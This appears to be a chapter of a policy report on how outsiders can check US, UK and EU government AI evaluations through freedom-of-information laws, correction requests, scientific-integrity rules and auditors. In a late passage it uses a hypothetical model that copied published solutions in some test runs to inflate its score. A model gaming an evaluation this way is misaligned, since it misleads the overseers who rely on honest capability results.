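| Who may ask | Anyone | Anyone | EU citizens, residents and companies |
| Time limit for a reply | 20 working days | 20 working days | 15 working days |
| Main secrecy exemption | Properly classified records | Anything from or about the intelligence agencies, and other records that national security requires to stay secret | Records whose release would harm public security |
| Who can overrule a refusal | A federal court | The Information Commissioner, then a tribunal | The EU's General Court |

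All three laws also protect commercial secrets and, to varying degrees, internal deliberations. An agency normally has to black out the exempt parts of a record and release the rest. It doesn't have to do new analysis, so a requester should ask for a file that already exists, such as "the table of results for each task in the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation". A request for "all evidence for the eight-month estimate" could lead to a dispute about what counts as evidence.

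People can also request records of an evaluator's dealings with companies. In March 2025, Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked NIST for messages containing terms such as "misinformation" between staff of the US AI Safety Institute and members of its consortium of outside organizations. Someone worried about companies' influence could similarly request every message in which a developer commented on a draft report.

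The American time limit has little effect in practice. Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer at the University of Illinois Chicago, sued NIST for records in October 2023 (*Bernstein v. National Institute of Standards and Technology*), and in May 2025 he still described his lawsuits over its encryption standards as ongoing. Protect Democracy also had to sue over the AI testing framework. A requester who can't afford a lawyer may never get a court to review a refusal.

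In Britain, freedom of information requests about AISI go to the Cabinet Office, which took it over from DSIT in July 2026. The exemption for intelligence agencies is the biggest obstacle because officials can withhold anything GCHQ supplied, directly or indirectly, without weighing the public interest in releasing it. They must weigh that interest before withholding other records on national security grounds. A separate exemption protects unfinished research that a public body intends to publish. A department can also refuse a request that would take more than 24 hours of work to answer, which rules out asking for thousands of transcripts. In recent years, departments have released everything requested in fewer than half of the cases they could answer.

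### Asking NIST for a correction

In the United States, people can also ask a federal agency to correct information it has published. The Information Quality Act of 2000 required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidelines on the quality of government information, and required agencies to set up correction procedures. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), some observers hoped the act would improve agencies' science, while others expected regulated companies to use it to slow new safety standards.

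At NIST, any "affected person", meaning anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by the information, may apply for a correction. The applicant must prove the error. The head of the division that published the information decides, normally within 60 days and never later than 120 without the applicant's consent. The applicant then has 30 days to appeal to a more senior official, and nobody involved in the first decision may take part in the appeal. Neither stage includes a hearing. Like other agencies, NIST sends its draft replies to OMB, a White House office, before releasing them.

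Few people use the procedure, and most who do get no correction. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 87 requests at 30 agencies from fiscal year 2010 through 2014, 61 of them at three agencies. Professional societies are the organizations best placed to spot scientific errors, but OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025) reports that they made no requests between fiscal years 2019 and 2023.

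Replies can be slow despite the time limits. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Petition for Rulemaking on Enforcement of the Information Quality Act* (2020) quotes OMB's complaint that agencies often take "a year or more" to give a substantive answer. In January 2026, White Coat Waste, which campaigns against government-funded animal experiments, sent a request concerning the National Institutes of Health. The health department replied exactly 120 days later that the review needed more time (HHS, 2026).

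NIST's reply to Bernstein in 2025 shows how the agency handles a technical complaint. NIST had published a report comparing encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. In *Section 515 of Public Law 106-554*, Bernstein (2025) objected to one figure in it, the processor time that a method called Classic McEliece needs to make a key. He argued that the figure was about four times too high because it came from old software, although NIST said in the report that it was assessing the latest version. He pointed NIST to the correct figures and said it could check them by running the software again.

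NIST (2025) refused the correction request after 89 days. It first argued that the report was a "fundamental research communication", which its correction rules don't cover. It also replied that it had copied the number accurately from a public source, that the source reflected the latest version, and that a better number would not have changed its conclusions. NIST offered little evidence on whether the number was right, and its letter doesn't mention running the software.

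Bernstein disclosed two interests in the outcome. He belonged to the team that designed Classic McEliece, and he helped run the rival measurement project he recommended. These interests are a reason to check his claim carefully, which anyone with a suitable processor could do.

### A request about the DeepSeek report

No correction request against a CAISI report appears to be public. A good first one could concern DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 32 percent on the hacking puzzles, which CAISI estimated from an undisclosed number of them and published without a margin of error. NIST's own policy requires most of its measurement results to come with a numerical statement of uncertainty. The request could go like this:

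1. *Identify the information.* Give the web address, the date and the exact figure. Cite the evaluation itself, because the rules exclude press releases.
2. *Explain how it affects you.* A company choosing between models uses the score. DeepSeek could claim that the score harms it.
3. *Name the rule.* Quote the uncertainty policy, and explain that a reader can't calculate the margin without knowing how many puzzles CAISI ran.
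4. *Propose a correction.* Ask CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, to add the number of puzzles, the method of choosing them and the margin of error.
5. *Leave out policy.* Whether the government should discourage the use of Chinese models is a different argument, and including it makes the request easier to dismiss.

The request must also include the applicant's contact details and a statement that it falls under section 515, the part of the spending law that contains the act.

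CAISI's easiest reply would be that the rules don't apply. NIST excludes from them "findings, reports, and other materials" that its employees publish, and it used a similar argument against Bernstein. But NIST also lists websites among the scientific information the rules cover, and CAISI published the score on an official web page as the center's own conclusion. The applicant should explain in the first letter why the rules cover the score, since there may not be another chance before the appeal.

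Even a refusal can be useful, because NIST has to answer each relevant argument point by point and agencies must post the correspondence online. CAISI would have to disclose the missing number or give a public reason for keeping it secret. The procedure could also help staff who are afraid to complain. PEER's *Information Quality Act* says that the group, which represents public employees, usually files its requests on behalf of federal scientists.

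### Why courts refuse to enforce corrections

An applicant who loses the appeal has almost no further recourse. In the leading case, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Salt Institute, a trade association, challenged government statements that eating less salt lowers blood pressure and sought the data behind a trial that supported the statements. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled against them, finding that the act gives outsiders no legal right to information or to its correctness. The act requires OMB and the agencies to write guidelines and procedures, but it does not guarantee the public any particular result.

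Government lawyers have further argued that courts can normally review only an agency's final action, meaning one with legal consequences, and that a refusal to change a web page usually has none. They also argue that Congress left these decisions to the agencies' discretion. The government has won most of the later cases too, though not always for the same reasons.

One practical reason for this reluctance is that judges have no special ability to decide questions such as how many hacking puzzles make a fair sample. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts have dealt with complex science largely by checking procedure, and that when they examine substance, they often ask whether a decision is plausible rather than correct.

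A developer may do better to challenge a decision based on the finding. If the Commerce Department restricted Model K because the model took control of 24 simulated networks, the restriction would have legal consequences, so the developer could argue in court that the department had ignored evidence of copied solutions. The court could examine the records the department relied on. Someone who only thinks the report is wrong could not bring this challenge.

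### The word "influential"

Stronger rules apply to *influential* scientific information, meaning information that an agency can reasonably expect to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The agency must be open enough about its data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the results. Under OMB's peer-review bulletin of December 2004, the agency must also have experts review the work before it is released, and must publish their report.

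The bulletin sets even stricter rules for a *highly influential scientific assessment*. An assessment falls in this category if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or if it is novel, controversial, precedent-setting or of significant interest to several agencies. A major report on a frontier model could easily qualify. The bulletin exempts some national security work where review would interfere with secrecy or speed.

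NIST maintains that it produces no influential science because it is not a regulator, so none of this currently helps anyone who wants to check CAISI. NIST already took that position in 2013, long before it tested AI models.

The reason is weak because OMB's test is whether a federal decision-maker relies on the information as a principal basis for a decision, and that person can work at another agency. The general definition also covers companies' decisions, and Budd argued that CAISI's research helps companies monitor and understand frontier AI. Not every CAISI report is influential, but NIST should decide case by case which ones are and publish its reasons.

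Congress may tighten the act. The House passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act* by 362 votes to 1 in February 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby's *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*. The bill would require agencies to base rules and guidance on the best reasonably available evidence. This requirement would have little effect on a test report that never becomes the basis of a rule or guidance.

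### The Gold Standard Science order

In May 2025, President Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order that seems to give outsiders much of what they need for an audit. It requires federal science to follow nine principles, including being reproducible, transparent and open about error. Agencies must publish the data and analyses behind influential findings, and the source code of any models used to produce them. Staff may not use the freedom-of-information exemption for internal deliberations to withhold those models unless the agency head approves in writing.

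Staff must document how uncertainty carries through every model they use. Public statements must match the analysis and mention the assumptions that matter. CAISI would better meet this rule if it stated in the headline that its "about eight months" figure depends on the choice of benchmarks and the definition of a lag.

Under guidance from OSTP (2025), the White House science office, research is reproducible if independent researchers can test a hypothesis by several methods and consistently get results that agree. That is closer to replication, as defined earlier, than to reproduction. NIST's information-quality rules require only that someone who analyzes the same data by the same methods would get a similar answer. CAISI's calculations could therefore meet NIST's standard even if independent researchers using other methods didn't reach the same conclusion.

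The order has two large gaps for AI testing. Its duty to publish data applies only to influential science, which NIST says it doesn't produce. The order also applies to national security work only as far as the agency head chooses. It gives outsiders no right to sue.

The main objection to the "Restoring Gold Standard Science" order is that a senior political appointee enforces it in each agency. The appointee oversees complaints, can correct the science, and can refer staff for discipline. FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science associations, objects in *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025) that the order does nothing to stop political interference before findings come out. Barbati-Dajches, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in *A Not So Happy Anniversary* (2026), says that career officials used to do this job. The order's text supports the worry,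 because the appointee "may" consult scientists but doesn't have to.

Supporters reply that scientists need the pressure. Ian Banks of the Foundation for American Innovation told the American Institute of Physics that scientific cultures resist change and that the order is a way to bring it about. The order also cites real disputes, such as one in which an appeals court rejected a fisheries agency's use of a worst-case whale forecast. But an agency can publish its data and uncertainties without letting a political appointee decide which findings are wrong.

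One clause, which discourages reliance on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions", could cause particular trouble for a state evaluator. Evaluators remove safeguards and give models large computing budgets because an attacker might do the same. An appointee who disliked a finding could call those conditions unrealistic and order a correction. The evaluator can best protect itself by stating beforehand which attacker the test represents.

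The Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026), which took effect in August, offers somewhat better safeguards. Anyone may file a written complaint, which an integrity officer has 14 days to assess. The officer can then appoint five department employees to investigate, three of them experts in the subject. The investigation, report and final decision can take another 157 days. The department must correct honest errors as well as fraud. The rules cover political appointees, and complaints about people who work directly under the secretary go to the inspector general.

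The officer chooses all five investigators and makes the final decision. If the secretary appoints no officer, the deputy secretary or someone the deputy picks does the job. The rules count omitting results from a research record as falsification, but they don't list delaying or suppressing a report as a violation. A complaint about the pause in CAISI's publications could therefore fail even if the pause was political. Bureaus with their own procedures use those instead of the department's. Barbati-Dajches found in May 2026 that NIST's policy didn't explain what happens after someone reports a violation, so the department's procedure may fill that gap.

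### British statistics and select committees

Britain regulates official figures more independently. A 2007 law created the UK Statistics Authority, whose regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, oversees a Code of Practice for Statistics. Under the code, departments should announce release dates in advance, explain their methods and uncertainties, and let statisticians rather than ministers control publication. Separate rules usually limit ministers' early access to the 24 hours before release.

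It is unclear whether AISI's figures fall under the code. The legal definition of official statistics includes those produced by a government department, and AISI is part of one. But in practice, departments label the figures they treat as official statistics, and AISI presents its results as research. AISI could end the uncertainty by voluntarily adopting the code for regular figures such as its cyber trend. The code suits individual tests less well because they have no fixed release dates.

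Anyone can complain to the regulator about a misleading use of figures. The regulator can't fine a minister, but it publishes its letters, which can be embarrassing. In 2017 the chair of the UK Statistics Authority publicly rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for repeating the claim that Britain would regain control of £350 million a week after leaving the EU. A complaint about AISI's figures could start with the government's claim that AI helps non-experts succeed at laboratory work, because the published odds concerned written protocols rather than laboratory work.

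Members of the public can also send written evidence to a House of Commons select committee. The committee can ask for documents and question officials, and the government normally responds to the committee's reports within two months. An outsider who has found a specific discrepancy can give the committee a question that is hard to evade. But civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, and the government will usually refuse a committee's request for classified results.

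### The glyphosate studies

The European Union went furthest in making companies' evidence public, after a dispute over glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. Their questions were somewhat different, as the cancer agency asked whether glyphosate could cause cancer at all and EFSA asked about its regulated use. The cancer agency also used public studies, while EFSA relied in addition on unpublished studies from manufacturers, which outsiders could not check.

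Four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for the cancer studies on glyphosate, and a researcher, Anthony Tweedale, asked for two toxicity studies. EFSA withheld much of the material to protect the companies' commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled both refusals. EU law gives priority to disclosing information about emissions into the environment. The court reasoned that farmers deliberately release glyphosate into the environment, and that the public has a right to know the effects of those emissions as well as their size.

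By then more than a million people had signed a petition asking for a ban on glyphosate and for EU approvals to be based on published studies. The EU adopted its transparency regulation in June 2019, and it has applied since March 2021. EFSA now publishes the studies in a company's application once the application has passed its initial checks, so outsiders can comment while their comments might still affect EFSA's conclusion. Companies can keep a short list of things confidential, such as manufacturing processes, but they have to justify each request.

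Companies must also notify EFSA of the studies they commission, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. The need for this became clearer in 2023, when the Swedish researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén compared pesticide files in the United States and Europe. They found that companies had given American regulators 35 studies on how pesticides affect developing brains, but had not given nine of these to European regulators.

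The new rules let critics argue about the glyphosate studies themselves, though they did not end the argument about the chemical, which the EU approved for another ten years in 2023. The regulation doesn't cover AI, and the court's reasoning about emissions won't help anyone who wants the AI Office's test results. But a register of tests would work just as well for AI. If developers and evaluators had to list each dangerous-capability test before running it, outsiders would know which results were missing, even if the tasks stayed secret.

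### Public auditors

Public auditors can demand records that outsiders can't. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and has a general legal right to see agencies' records. That right doesn't depend on the June 2026 order on AI testing, which Hickok criticized for giving the office no role. The office can sue an agency that refuses, although the law lets the president block access to some intelligence records. It usually starts work at the request of a committee or a member of Congress, so an outsider needs to persuade one of them first.

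Inspectors general work inside government departments but also report to Congress. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine CAISI, and the NSA's could examine the classified benchmark. Anyone can send them a complaint, including an employee who wants to remain anonymous. They are well suited to finding out who ordered a change to a report, but the president can dismiss them.

Britain's National Audit Office can see the documents it needs to judge whether a department spends money efficiently and effectively. Its head decides what to investigate, and neither ministers nor Parliament can overrule that decision. The office may not question the merits of government policy, but it could examine whether AISI's £66 million a year buys reliable tests, because that is a question about value for money.

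None of the three auditors is known to have published an audit of how AISI or CAISI reached a dangerous-capability finding. The National Audit Office reported in 2024 on the government's own use of AI, which is a different subject. Anyone who wants such an audit should check the auditors' lists of current work and then propose one specific finding to examine, since a general inquiry into AI safety would probably produce a report about budgets and staffing.

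### Demands meant to cause delay

Companies can use any of these rights to obstruct an agency. The Center for Effective Government's *Docket of Data Quality Petitions* lists five industry-sponsored petitions against documents that restricted logging to protect the northern goshawk. GAO examined whether such requests had harmed rulemaking (*Information Quality Act*, 2006) but could not tell, because agencies did not have to track the effects.

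The best-known dispute is over what critics called EPA's "secret science" rule. In 2018 EPA proposed to stop relying on important studies unless their underlying data were public. That would have threatened research linking air pollution to early deaths, because the researchers had promised to keep participants' medical records confidential. The milder final rule, issued in January 2021, gave such studies less weight and let EPA's administrator make exceptions. A federal court threw it out a few weeks later at the new administration's request. Barbati-Dajches writes that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had used similar language for decades, and fears that the 2025 order will help future rules like it survive.

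The rule's defenders had a serious argument. Air pollution limits cost companies and consumers billions of dollars, and those paying have good reason to want the evidence checked by someone who didn't produce it. Peer reviewers rarely reanalyze the data, and some well-known findings in other fields have failed when other scientists repeated the work.

But checking the data doesn't require publishing them. In the 1990s, critics demanded the records behind two major air pollution studies. The researchers gave the records to the Health Effects Institute, which EPA and carmakers jointly fund. Its independent team reanalyzed the data and in 2000 broadly confirmed the results, without releasing anyone's medical records. EPA's rule would still have counted the data's confidentiality against the studies.

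Procedure also takes time and work when everyone acts in good faith. Caputo notes that EPA's latest change to its fine-particle limit, the subject of the clean-air committee's advice, took three years and drew 700,000 comments. A state evaluator with CAISSI's budget could spend most of its time answering letters, so it needs a way to decide which to answer first.

Suppose Model K's developer writes that the model copied a published solution in runs 7, 19 and 31, so the score should be 21 rather than 24. The developer doesn't dispute the other 21 successes, and the evaluator can check the claim in an afternoon. The developer has an interest in a lower score, but that doesn't affect whether the transcripts show copying.

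A developer might demand that the evaluator publish every task and transcript, for every model it has ever tested, and withdraw its finding until everything is public. Meeting this demand would destroy the test, because published tasks would end up in training data. If the developer also refuses to let an independent reviewer read the files in confidence, it is probably more interested in delaying the finding than in learning whether it is correct.

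Another sign is whether the critic applies the same standard to welcome findings. Lupia, Goodman and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Response to OSTP Agency Guidance for Implementing Gold Standard Science* that criticisms should meet the same standards as the claims they attack. A developer that wants 100 runs before it accepts that its model is dangerous should not advertise the model as safe after ten. They also see merit in error bounties, which pay people for finding mistakes. An evaluator could offer one for its published scores and pay only for demonstrable errors, which would reward precise complaints but not vague ones.
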